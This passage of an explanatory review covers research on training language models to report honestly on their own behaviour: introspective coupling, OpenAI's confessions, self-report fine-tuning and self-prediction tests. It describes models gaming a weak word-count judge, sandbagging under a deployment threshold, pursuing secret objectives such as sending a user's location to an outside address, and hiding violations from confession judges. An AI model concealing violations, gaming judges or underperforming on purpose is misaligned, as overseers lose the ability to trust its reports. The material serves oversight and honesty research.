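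with the sum running over the possible answers y. If the original model chose A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and the current model does the same, the penalty is zero. If the current model is split evenly between A and B, the penalty is about 0.19. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and in the main experiments it was 1.

The penalty reduced the drift without eliminating it. On about one in five multiple-choice questions, the trained model differed from the original in its answer with the cue, its answer without it, or both. In these cases the labels can be wrong about the trained model, as in this example:

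| | Answer with the hint | Answer without the hint | True report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | "The response would change to B" |
| Trained model | B | B | "The response would not change from B" |

Guo and colleagues found that the trained model gave the second report more often than the first, which it would give if it had learned only to recite its labels. They call this introspective coupling: the reports fit the current model better than they fit the model that supplied the labels. They found it in three tasks, with a separately trained model for each.

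| Task | Cue | Reports that matched current behaviour where the two versions disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a multiple-choice question from MMLU | A line such as "Hint: A" | 79% |
| Judge whether the writer of a Reddit story behaved badly | An instruction that presents the story as someone's Reddit post | 82% |
| Refuse or comply with a request | A description of the user, such as a sex education teacher | 63% |

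The third task is harder because the model has to predict whether another model will classify its free-form reply as a refusal. Across all new MMLU questions, the reports were right about the current model 88% of the time and about the original model 78.5%.

Without the penalty, the result reversed and the reports fitted the original model better. Behaviour also drifted much further during training, with both answers still matching the original model's on about 54% of questions, against 86% with the penalty.

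Guo and colleagues tested whether training had simply made Qwen's behaviour easier for anyone to predict. They took a fresh copy of the original Qwen and trained it on correct reports about the trained model. The copy was right about the trained model 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the trained model itself, which had never seen those correct reports. The comparison is imperfect because the copy's reports also drifted towards its own behaviour, which would have lowered its accuracy somewhat, but the result still counts against the simpler explanation. The effect also appeared in four other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

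### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling depends on how well the labels match the model's current behaviour throughout training. They first varied λ over five orders of magnitude. Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005 and remained at higher values. The model's behaviour also became much closer to the original model's at about that value.

That result fits their hypothesis, but it doesn't separate the effect of closeness to the labels from the effect of closeness to the original model. They therefore made new labels at every training step, with a chosen share describing what the model currently did and the rest giving a random wrong answer. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or below, the reports fitted neither version of the model well. Behaviour matched the original model's on about half the questions in every run, so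 closeness to the original can't explain the difference.

This experiment shows how inaccurate the labels can be before coupling is lost. It doesn't show that old labels produce coupling, because most labels in the successful runs described the current model.

In another experiment, labels from Llama 3.1 8B replaced some or all of Qwen's, while the penalty still held Qwen to its own original behaviour. Even when all the labels described Llama, Qwen's reports fitted its own current behaviour better than they fitted Llama's or the original Qwen's. But the substitution reduced the share of reports that were right about the current model from 88% to 69%.

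Two further results suggest that agreement with the labels is not the whole explanation. The first concerns the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At higher rates, the model drifted further from the behaviour its labels described, so the hypothesis predicts weaker coupling. Instead, the gap between the two scores grew. The reports became less accurate about both versions of the model, but their accuracy about the old version fell faster. At the lowest rate, there was no coupling.

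The second concerns adapters, which many developers train instead of the whole model. An adapter's rank determines how complex a change it can make. Coupling was absent at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96 and grew with rank up to 256, the highest tested. Behaviour still drifted with small adapters, so a lack of drift can't fully explain why coupling was absent.

In an earlier abstract, Guo and colleagues wrote that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behaviour. In the later version, they dropped "only" and treated the learning-rate result as an open problem.

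### Why Llama's labels worked and random errors did not

The experiments seem to conflict. Training failed when 60% of the labels were right and the rest were random. But it worked with Llama's labels, even though the correct reports for Llama and the original Qwen agreed on only 53% of examples.

Qwen's behaviour matched Llama's on a steady 55% of questions, however many of the labels came from Llama. Training therefore didn't make Llama's labels more accurate by making Qwen more like Llama.

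The learning rate is a better explanation. To test random errors, Guo and colleagues used a rate five times as high as in their main experiments. They explain in a footnote that at the usual rate, random errors did little damage to the reports even when few labels were right, so the experiment could not have shown a threshold. The 70% figure applies to one model, one task and an unusually high learning rate, so developers shouldn't use it as a general safety limit.

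Random label errors should in principle be fairly harmless. If 60% of labels are right and the rest are spread evenly over three wrong answers, each wrong answer appears only about 13% of the time, so the right report is still by far the best guess. A learner that averaged over many examples would find it, but a model that takes large training steps may react too strongly to individual wrong labels.

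Llama's labels are true descriptions of a model that sees the same hints as Qwen and often picks the same answers. They can teach Qwen that the task is to work out an answer without the hint, and the easiest way to do so may be to work out its own answer. Qwen could instead have learned to describe Llama, because Llama's errors follow a pattern. For that reason, one might expect these errors to do more harm than random ones, as with the human simulator.

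This last explanation is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by comparing random errors with Llama's labels at the same learning rate and level of agreement.

### Reports about newly trained behaviour

If the labels teach a general way of reporting, a model should also be able to report on behaviour it acquires elsewhere. Guo and colleagues tested this with invented science questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". Nobody can know the answers, so any consistent way of answering has to come from the model. They trained Qwen on answers to some of these questions while training it on reports about ordinary MMLU questions. None of the training reports were about invented questions.

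The model's reports were right for 90.5% of the invented questions whose answers it had learned, and for 79.8% of new invented questions, for which it had seen neither answers nor reports. A second model, with the same report training but no invented questions, could explain the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

The second figure needs careful interpretation because part of the task was easy. The model nearly always followed the hint on the new questions, so it could safely assume it would. But it also had to state which answer it would have given without the hint, and those answers were spread about equally across the four options. Someone who knew only these two tendencies would be right about a quarter of the time. The reports must have drawn on whatever determined the model's arbitrary choices.

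Guo and colleagues also mixed report training with more realistic material: ordinary chatbot conversations, unusually warm replies that make a model more inclined to agree with users, general web text, and direct refusals of harmful requests. Each mixture changed the model's behaviour on the original task, and its reports changed accordingly.

Most general abilities changed by about two percentage points or less in the two training mixtures tested. However, the model trained on refusal reports and web text lost 6.7 points on a truthfulness test and about 5 on school mathematics. The experiment doesn't show how much of this loss came from the reports rather than the web text.

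### Do answering and reporting share a process?

To look for a shared internal process, Guo and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the model's answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one prompt's run into the other's, at one layer and token at a time. Each time, they measured how far the copy moved the model's answer towards the answer for the first prompt:

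effect = (score after copying − score for second prompt) / (score for first prompt − score for second prompt)

An effect of 0 means copying made no difference, and 1 means it fully reproduced the first prompt's result. The effect on the report was measured the same way.

In the coupled model, copying changed the answer and the report in largely the same places. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. Some overlap is expected because both tasks start from the same text, but that can't explain the differences between the models. Atkinson and colleagues found a similar difference between models that reported implanted preferences accurately and models that didn't.

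These correlations concern the answer with the hint. A report also has to state the answer without it, and there the evidence is weaker. The effects on that answer and on the report were correlated when Guo and colleagues copied from a prompt where the hint mattered to one where it didn't, but not in the other direction. They have no explanation for the asymmetry. This measurement was also noisier, because the prompts with and without the hint shared fewer tokens.

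### What kind of access this is

The results on invented questions are hard to explain unless the model uses something about itself that its text doesn't reveal. Binder and colleagues suggest a simple mechanism called self-simulation, in which the model internally works out what it would answer and then reports a property of that answer. A model that does this needs no new labels when its behaviour changes, because the simulation changes too.

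A model can find out how it tends to behave by simulating itself, but this doesn't show it how it reached an answer. Similarly, a person can redo 24 × 36 to find out what they would get without remembering how they did it before.

Other experiments have found no such access. *Would this change your answer?* describes a test with the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both models learned to predict how edits to a prompt would affect Qwen's behaviour, and Llama did as well as Qwen. They also did equally well when trained to predict Llama's behaviour. These questions covered many kinds of behaviour in long, free-form responses, whereas Guo and colleagues mostly asked about a single letter or verdict. A model may be able to simulate such a short answer internally but not a page of text, which could explain why the results differ.

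Models may be unable to answer questions about their general tendencies for a similar reason. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models to predict properties of their answers to single prompts. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general descriptions of its behaviour and its actual behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesise that a model computes its answer to a prompt while reading that prompt, but never computes in one place how often it behaves a certain way across many situations.

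Blandfort and Pawar also trained models directly on such rates, with questions like "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" This clearly changed how readily the models said yes, most of all in Llama. They conclude that Llama's new self-description partly fits its behaviour before this training. Their table seems to show the opposite. As labelled, it gives a correlation of 0.93 between Llama's predictions and its new behaviour, and 0.74 with its old behaviour, which it was trained to predict. Only Qwen2.5 72B's predictions clearly fitted its old behaviour better (0.95 versus 0.85). The evidence that models describe their old behaviour is therefore mixed.

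The evidence for coupling is also narrow so far. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of cue, and they always asked about a cue they had identified in advance. They have not shown that a model trained on hints can report why it refused a request, or name an influence that nobody asked about.

### When to make new labels

The simplest way to keep labels valid is to train reports last, when the model's other behaviour is settled. *Would this change your answer?* recommends this order. In its experiment, a drift penalty on 1% of the training samples kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so the old labels still described it. The penalty didn't make the model's predictions more accurate.

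If report training has to run alongside other training, fixed labels may still be enough, but the developer needs to check. This takes a set of questions that the training doesn't use. At regular intervals, the developer can rerun the current model on them with and without the cue and measure four things:

1. How often the labels from the original model still describe the current one.
2. How often the model's reports describe the current model.
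3. Which version the reports match when the two versions differ.
4. How often the cue changes the answer at all.

If the first figure falls while the second stays high, the reports are tracking the model's changes and new labels aren't urgent. If the reports begin to match the old version where the two differ, the developer should make new labels or strengthen the penalty. The developer should monitor the second figure even when the reports match the current version better than the old one, because at high learning rates they did so while becoming less accurate overall. Small adapters and very low learning rates need extra checks, since coupling did not appear with either.

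The fourth figure shows whether a model could score well by always reporting no change. In the refusal task, a role description so rarely turned compliance into refusal that the model never learned to report that change. New labels can't fix this problem, so the developer needs different prompts on which the model's behaviour varies.

Labels from another model can save money when the two models behave similarly, but Qwen's drop from 88% to 69% is a reason to use a model's own labels where possible. Reinforcement learning calls for more caution, because Guo and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and their results don't show that rewards based on old behaviour are safe. For reinforcement learning, Cheah and colleagues' advice to compute the reward from current behaviour at each step still makes sense. For reports about general tendencies, the developer should measure the behaviour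 again after each round of training and judge the reports against the new measurements.

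## Training a model to admit what it did wrong

A model can lose reward by admitting that it broke an instruction, as in the earlier example with the forbidden cue. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to remove this conflict by requesting and scoring the admission separately. They call it a confession. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced the method, and Barak, Wu and colleagues explain why they expect it to work in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026).

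### A second output with its own score

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce confessions. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward covers everything that matters about the answer, such as correctness, style and safety.
2. A system message, which is a message outside the user's part of the conversation, asks for a confession about that answer.
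3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the analysis and the coverage of the uncertainties.
5. Training applies this score only to the confession, so an admission can neither lower nor raise the reward for the answer.

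Suppose that the judge of confessions accepts a false denial half the time and a true admission 80% of the time. For a model that uses the forbidden cue, the worked case then looks like this:

| | One score for everything | Separate scores: answer | Separate scores: confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals the cue | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Admits the cue | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Admitting to using the cue now carries no penalty and earns the model more reward. But the answer itself still earns 0.90 when the model uses the cue, compared with 0.60 when it works unaided, so this training doesn't discourage the violation. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

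The judge assesses the evidence in the confession, so it doesn't need a label stating whether the model broke a rule. Developers can therefore add confessions to ordinary reinforcement learning tasks and don't need tasks designed to tempt a model into misbehaving.

### Why an admission may be easier than a cover-up

A model could in principle learn to fool the judge of its confessions, just as models learn to fool judges of answers. Barak and colleagues expect it to learn to confess honestly instead, because admitting a violation is easier than doing the original task well. They imagine a programming problem on which the model has a 10% chance of writing a proper solution and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Tricking the judge is therefore the likelier way to get a reward for the answer, but to get a reward for the confession, the model only has to show how it did so.

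The judge of confessions may be just as easy to fool, so that it accepts a false account half the time. Honesty still earns more if the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time. In general, honesty wins if

P(judge accepts a true admission) > P(judge accepts a false account)

Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. A model that deliberately broke a rule can point to the evidence, such as a line of code that returns the expected test result. The judge then has to verify one stated fault, which is easier than searching the whole answer for faults. Both reasons apply best to blatant and deliberate violations.

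### When silence pays

A commenter on the post described a case in which the same comparison favours silence. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would notice only 0.1% of the time, but the judge would misunderstand a truthful explanation of the tampering 5% of the time and mark it as inaccurate. The judge would then accept 99.9% of confessions that admit a few minor faults but omit the tampering, and 95% of confessions that explain it.

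A true admission therefore increases the model's expected reward only if the judge is more likely to catch an omission than to misunderstand the admission. Subtle violations don't meet this condition, because they are hard to notice and hard to explain. A model trained on such cases would learn to write what the judge will believe, like the human simulator in the vault example.

The OpenAI researchers replied that a model can't predict the judge perfectly, so admitting is the safer choice, especially if the judge has more computing time than the model. They were also adding a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. Both measures could work in the reader's example, but they would have to be strong. More computing time would have to raise the chance of detection from 0.1% to over 5%. If detection stays at 0.1% and a misunderstood admission earns 0, a penalty L makes silence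 the worse choice only when

0.999 − 0.001 × L < 0.95

or when L is greater than 49 times the reward for an accepted confession. A penalty that large could also lead a model to list every conceivable fault.

The reader suggested a bonus for the most serious true admission. The bonus needs to be only about 5% of the normal reward if the judge interprets the admission correctly 95% of the time, but about four times the normal reward if the judge does so only 20% of the time. But a large bonus also rewards invented violations that the judge accepts as true.

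The researchers also noted that a judge may be unable to determine whether a borderline request deserved a refusal, but it can easily tell that the confession should mention the difficulty. Training can therefore reward that mention every time, without having to catch the model doing wrong. They hope truthful confession will become a reflex, even when the model could stay silent without being caught. They also expect that a capable model might try to get around the reflex by adding material to its own context that makes the confession inaccurate, and they don't yet know how to prevent this.

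### What confession training changed

OpenAI tested the argument by using a deliberately weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, a letter had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model put the required word count in brackets after each sentence, but one sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words in the published version.

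As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the word limits. The same weak judge graded the confessions, yet the share that admitted a broken limit rose to nearly 100%. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model reported that it had tried to alternate the counts and had annotated them, but had failed. The judge could verify this confession much more easily than find the fault unaided.

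The result shows that a weak judge doesn't always produce bad confessions. But we can't tell how much of the improvement came from confession training, because OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment with only the answer rewards. The task also suits the method unusually well, since anyone can count the words.

OpenAI reports that, on a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all the model's answers, not just those in which it broke an instruction. If it broke instructions in half of its answers, it would have left about 9% of its violations unconfessed.

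Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Each test had its own definition of bad behaviour, and a separate judge sorted the confessions into five groups:

- The confession names an objective that the answer failed because of the bad behaviour.
- It mentions the behaviour elsewhere, for example among the uncertainties.
- It says that the model is unsure whether the behaviour occurred.
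- It doesn't mention the behaviour.
- It claims that the behaviour did not occur.

Training moved many confessions from "unsure" to a clear admission of failure when the bad behaviour had occurred. It changed little in the other cases because most of those confessions were already correct. The model had therefore not simply learned to admit everything.

Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The prompt said the developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted it had submitted wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. The OpenAI researchers agree that confessions currently reveal what a model did better than why. Establishing why requires a counterfactual test that reruns the prompt without the threat, and confession training includes no such reruns.

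Barak and colleagues also tested how well an automated monitor could detect hidden influences on a model's answers when given the model's confession, its chain of thought or both. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, although confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests asked whether a hint had affected an answer. Following a hint doesn't necessarily break an instruction, so a confession organized around instructions can easily leave it out.

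### Teaching admission through deliberate mistakes

Self-report fine-tuning uses no judge during training. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, which gave them 770 short conversations. The assistant answers correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the other half, for example by saying that cell death from injury or disease is called "apoptosis". The user then asks whether the previous response was true, and the assistant always answers honestly. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with supervised fine-tuning on both the answers and the admissions.

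Li and colleagues then tested the model on much longer tasks, in which a system message gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, it had to book travel for a group of visitors but secretly choose only American Airlines flights, although others were far cheaper. In another, it had to plan a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden goal.

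They scored the replies with F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that were true) and recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. After training, its average F1 was 0.98, and it falsely admitted a hidden objective in at most 1% of the cases without one. Under further questioning, it revealed 28 to 100% of the details of its objectives, depending on the task, compared with none before training. When Li and colleagues also gave the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning, it still revealed as much on three of the four tasks.

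The model could still carry out its hidden objectives and avoid detection just as well. The training changed how it answered questions about those objectives, much as a separate confession reward is meant to do.

These tests measure willingness to disclose and require little self-knowledge. The hidden objective was in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. Li and colleagues also had the trained model answer questions about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. The trained model detected hidden objectives nearly as well, though it revealed fewer details and no longer resisted the cover stories. The method might work less well for objectives that a model has acquired in training and can't put into words.

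The admissions could also reflect lower obedience rather than greater honesty. Admitting the objective meant disobeying the system message, and the training made the model less obedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with a system message, the model followed the system message 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but probably wasn't the main cause. A cleaner test would let the model be honest without breaking an instruction.

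Two variations on the training data help explain why such simple examples had such wide effects. In the first, Li and colleagues kept the wrong answers in the conversations but trained the model only on the admissions. The model then revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. The original GPT-4.1 already admitted such mistakes correctly 99% of the time, so it had little to learn. In the second, they trained the model only to give wrong answers, and the rate of correct admissions fell to 72%. The full method therefore seems to make the model less honest about its answers and correct this at the same time, and the correction carries over to other situations.

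The other variation used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Li and colleagues trained one version to label its answers true or false according to the facts, and another according to what the model apparently believed. The wider effect largely disappeared when the labels matched the facts but contradicted the model's beliefs, and much of it returned when the labels matched those beliefs. To teach honesty, a developer therefore needs labels that agree with what the model can tell about its own answer, even where a better-informed judge would disagree.

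As a side effect, the full method causes the model to make more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training data. Chaurasia, Tan and Li looked for a way to avoid this in a 2026 follow-up, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*. They got better results by training on mistakes that the model hadn't made itself. This seems to contradict the result of the first variation, so it is still unclear whether a model has to learn from its own mistakes.

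### Honesty or thoroughness?

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested honesty training on a wider range of dishonest models. The research summary *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes 32 test models with different forms of dishonesty. The researchers trained the models on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, using examples unrelated to the tests. The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when they added instructions to be honest. Training a separate honest persona did worse than these simpler methods.

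The answers that remained false are hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that models trained to lie often don't believe the opposite of what they say. The training may have changed what such a model represents as true, in which case an honest answer would still be false.

One of Wang's colleagues compared this study with self-report fine-tuning and OpenAI's confessions, and argued that honesty training carries over to new situations only if the model would have been dishonest on the training tasks. If a model already gives a true report, training it to give the same report teaches it nothing about honesty. The experiment with only admissions supports this view. Wang and colleagues' training met the condition because their prompts encouraged deception.

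It is less clear that OpenAI's did. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without special training, and most of the training tasks gave it no reason to mislead in a confession. OpenAI's researchers examined the trained model's incorrect confessions and found that almost all came from confusion or ambiguous instructions. They analyzed the model before training in the same way and found no deliberate omissions there either. If there was no deception to remove, the training must have improved the confessions in some other way, most likely by making the model check its answer more thoroughly.

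The OpenAI researchers accepted much of this, agreeing that their tests provoked bad behaviour in the answers but not necessarily dishonest confessions. They rejected the idea that the model had merely learned the preferences of its training judge. That judge scored the overall accuracy of each confession, while a different judge in the tests checked whether the model had confessed to one particular behaviour, such as answering questions wrongly on purpose.

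The researchers could not rule out a subtler effect of length. The training judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer confession contains more sentences that another judge might read as an admission. False admissions increased slightly on some tests. The researchers think honesty may have improved as well. They point to the word-count task, in which the model had learned to deceive the judge of its answers though no one had trained it to. They also argue that trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest.

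A thorough confession helps a developer find mistakes whichever of these explanations is right. But which one is right matters for predicting what a model will do when it has a strong reason to hide something, and the thoroughness of its other confessions is no assurance that it will confess then.

OpenAI could help settle the matter by repeating the word-count training without rewarding confessions, and asking for confessions at each stage. Its researchers expect the confessions' accuracy to stay flat. Their critic expects no decline and perhaps an improvement, since a model that has learned a trick may also be better at recognizing it. If accuracy did improve, some of the rise to nearly 100% would have happened without the reward for confessing.

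Tests of honesty training also need a comparison with training on false labels. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment in which models learned to judge whether a text's author was male or female, some from true labels and others from false ones. The researchers then asked the models about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The training changed the models' answers, but the change was the same for true and false labels. If the researchers had used only true labels, they might have attributed the change to honesty when something else in the training caused it.

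### Concealing, not checking and not knowing

A missing admission can have three causes, and each calls for a different remedy. The word-count task can illustrate all of them.

| Failure | Example | Can a separate reward for honesty repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing | The model has worked out that a sentence has 20 words but reports 12 | Yes, if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false accounts |
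| Not checking | The model could count the words but assumes that the brackets are right | Yes, if checking earns enough extra reward |
| Not knowing | The model counts wrongly or misunderstands which sentences the limit covers | Hardly, because it lacks the information for a true report |

The incentive argument addresses concealment, and self-report fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that training can reduce it. The original GPT-4.1 denied the hidden objective in its prompt, while the trained model admitted it. But a model can also hide a great deal without asserting anything false, as Anthropic points out in research on lie detectors. The list of instructions in a confession helps here because the model has to say something about each one.

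At present, confession training probably most often fixes a model's failure to check its work. A developer can test for this failure by having the model number every word before it confesses. If the wrong confessions then disappear, the model was able to find its mistake but hadn't checked.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) added examples of checking solutions to the training data for a grid puzzle. The model then began to check its own solutions and conclude that they had failed, which it had rarely done before.

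Even a model that has the evidence may not use it. Feng and colleagues also trained small models on Countdown, a task that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. Inserting a message that the answer was wrong did not make the models admit failure more consistently. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission had more effect. Some silent failures may therefore occur because the model never begins the report, rather than because it is concealing anything. A system message that demands a confession removes this obstacle.

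The third failure, not knowing, is the hardest to repair. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models seldom retract their wrong answers, and that they fail to do so when they internally represent the answer as correct. Changing this internal representation changed whether the models retracted the answer. An honest model would behave the same way, because it would have no reason to retract an answer it represents as correct.

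These errors survive training because always reporting success can be the model's best guess, just as never mentioning a cue can earn a high reward. If the model misunderstands an instruction and 20 of its 100 answers break it, but all 100 look equally good to the model, it earns the most reward for accuracy by reporting success every time. A stricter judge wouldn't help the model find the 20 failures, and a heavier penalty for missing them could only make it report failure on all 100.

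The judge may also misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the model, and the confession then earns a high score even though the user meant something else. The section on uncertainties partly helps, because a model can often detect that an instruction has two readings even when it can't determine which one the user intended. When the model doesn't detect the ambiguity, the developer has to give it better information, clearer instructions or a better way to check.

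### Admissions of things the model did not do

Training that rewards admissions can also produce false ones, and some models produce them without such training. *Did you lie?* reports that when Llama 3.3 70B was asked about four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as promoting itself, it admitted to them on 17.5 to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of these admissions may be true, because one of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do.

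A detailed confession isn't necessarily more reliable than a vague one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had learned from a harmless model and had no hidden habit to confess, but still confessed to a specific and sinister-sounding goal. Its confessions shared a general theme of maximizing engagement and data, and the question largely determined the details. Because a model can build a confession from material in the question, developers should always put the same questions to models that have nothing to confess.

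### Keeping admissions through later training

Feng and colleagues found that a model which admits its failures does not reliably keep doing so while it learns something else. They began with a small Qwen model that already reported many of its failures at Countdown, then rewarded it only for solving the puzzles. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds. The final models solved between 34 and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26 to 90% of their failures.

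Tiny changes were enough to produce such differences. Splitting the same training data into smaller batches changes only how the computer rounds numbers, yet the rate of admissions ranged from 19 to 85% across six such set-ups. In the most extreme test, ten runs that continued from the same half-trained model ended with rates between 11 and 88%. The reward didn't specify when the model should admit failure, so what the model learned depended heavily on chance. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same wide spread.

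Reinforcement learning can't strengthen admissions that a model has stopped producing, so rewarding them directly can fail. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried a penalty for drifting from the starting model, applied only to failed answers in the correct format. In the Qwen runs, this penalty cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 19 to 9 percentage points, though the models solved fewer puzzles. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, it also reduced false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures and silent failures from 21% to 2%.

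*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an honest reporter in an adapter, a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the reporter therefore can't change the model's ordinary behaviour, whereas confessions and self-report fine-tuning change the same weights that produce the answers. Later training of the main model could still make the reporter less accurate, so the developer has to test the old adapter on the changed model.

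## Testing whether a trained model reports or guesses

Training can make a model's reports more accurate without making them draw on the process they describe. Nisbett and Wilson's participants relied on a shared theory of how people make judgments, and a model trained on thousands of counterfactual labels may have learned a similar theory of its own habits. One such theory might be that it gives in to professors on history questions but not on arithmetic. Reports based on a theory like this can be accurate in typical cases and still be wrong when the model does something unusual.

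### The self-against-other test

Nisbett and Wilson wanted to compare people's reports with an observer's guesses. Binder and colleagues designed the corresponding test for language models:

1. Choose a target model and collect its answers to many prompts.
2. Turn each answer into a question about a hypothetical case. For example, ask what the second character of the model's answer would be if someone gave it a certain list of animals to continue.
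3. Fine-tune the target model on these questions and the correct answers.
4. Fine-tune a second model on the same questions and answers, so that it learns the same facts about the target.
5. Compare their predictions on new prompts, then swap the two models' roles and repeat.

Binder and colleagues trained the models on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested them on six others. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The table shows how often each model's predictions were right.

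| Predictor | Target: Llama 3.1 70B | Target: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. If general ability had decided the result, GPT-4o, the more capable model, would have been the better predictor of both. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

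The models also learned to predict the probabilities of their own answers, although the training examples recorded only the most likely answer. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect self-predictor, asked for the second character, would answer "a" with a probability of 70%. On this kind of task, training a model to predict itself reduced the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it to predict another model left the error at 21.3.

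However, models could not predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage on questions about influence, which is the kind of question the professor's opinion raises. When asked whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

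### What a win or a tie shows

If the target model predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, it may have used information about itself. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make one a poor predictor of the other. Swapping their roles rules out a difference in general ability, but not this mismatch. Even if the target model did use information about itself, it may only have simulated its own behavior, which doesn't reveal what caused that behavior.

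A tie shows that the target's reports were no more accurate than those of an outsider with the same evidence. A developer could then ask the outsider instead, which may be cheaper or easier to trust. But a tie does not show that the target lacks information about itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines privileged access as an advantage that a model has "under appropriate elicitation", so someone can always blame a tie on how the researchers questioned or trained the target.

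Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether their computation had changed. He compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing. The models' AUROC was 0.5007. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham run, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

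The models' activations contained information about the changes that their answers did not convey. A probe reading the same activations in two of the models detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, though the changes were new to it. One ordinary model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident when Ferrara had altered its activations, and its confidence alone distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

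### Models that explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the test to what happens inside a model as well as to its answers. They trained explainer models on three tasks and used other interpretability methods to find the correct answers:

- **Describing features:** The explainer receives a pattern from the target's activations and describes the kind of text that produces it, such as names of cities.
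- **Predicting the effect of swapped activations:** The target completes "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the output changes and what it becomes.
- **Predicting the effect of removing a hint:** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint and what it would be.

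On the first task, Llama 3.1 8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the same size, was also among the best explainers. Explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The advantage on this task therefore seems to come from resembling the target, and a closely related model may do nearly as well as the target itself. An unrelated model is a weak comparison because it also has to learn to translate activations from an unfamiliar format.

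Hint removal avoids the translation problem because both explainers see only text. When Qwen was the target, Qwen predicted the complete result correctly 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Qwen's F1 score for predicting whether the answer would change at all was 87.0, and Llama's was 70.5. Without training, Qwen predicted only 8.9% of the complete results correctly.

The result was less favourable in the other direction, because Qwen was better than Llama at explaining both models on this task. Li and colleagues still see evidence of privileged access, since each model explained itself better than it explained the other. This is reasonable, because if Qwen's behaviour were simply easier to explain, Llama would also have explained Qwen better than itself. But a developer would still have got a more accurate account of Llama from Qwen than from Llama itself.

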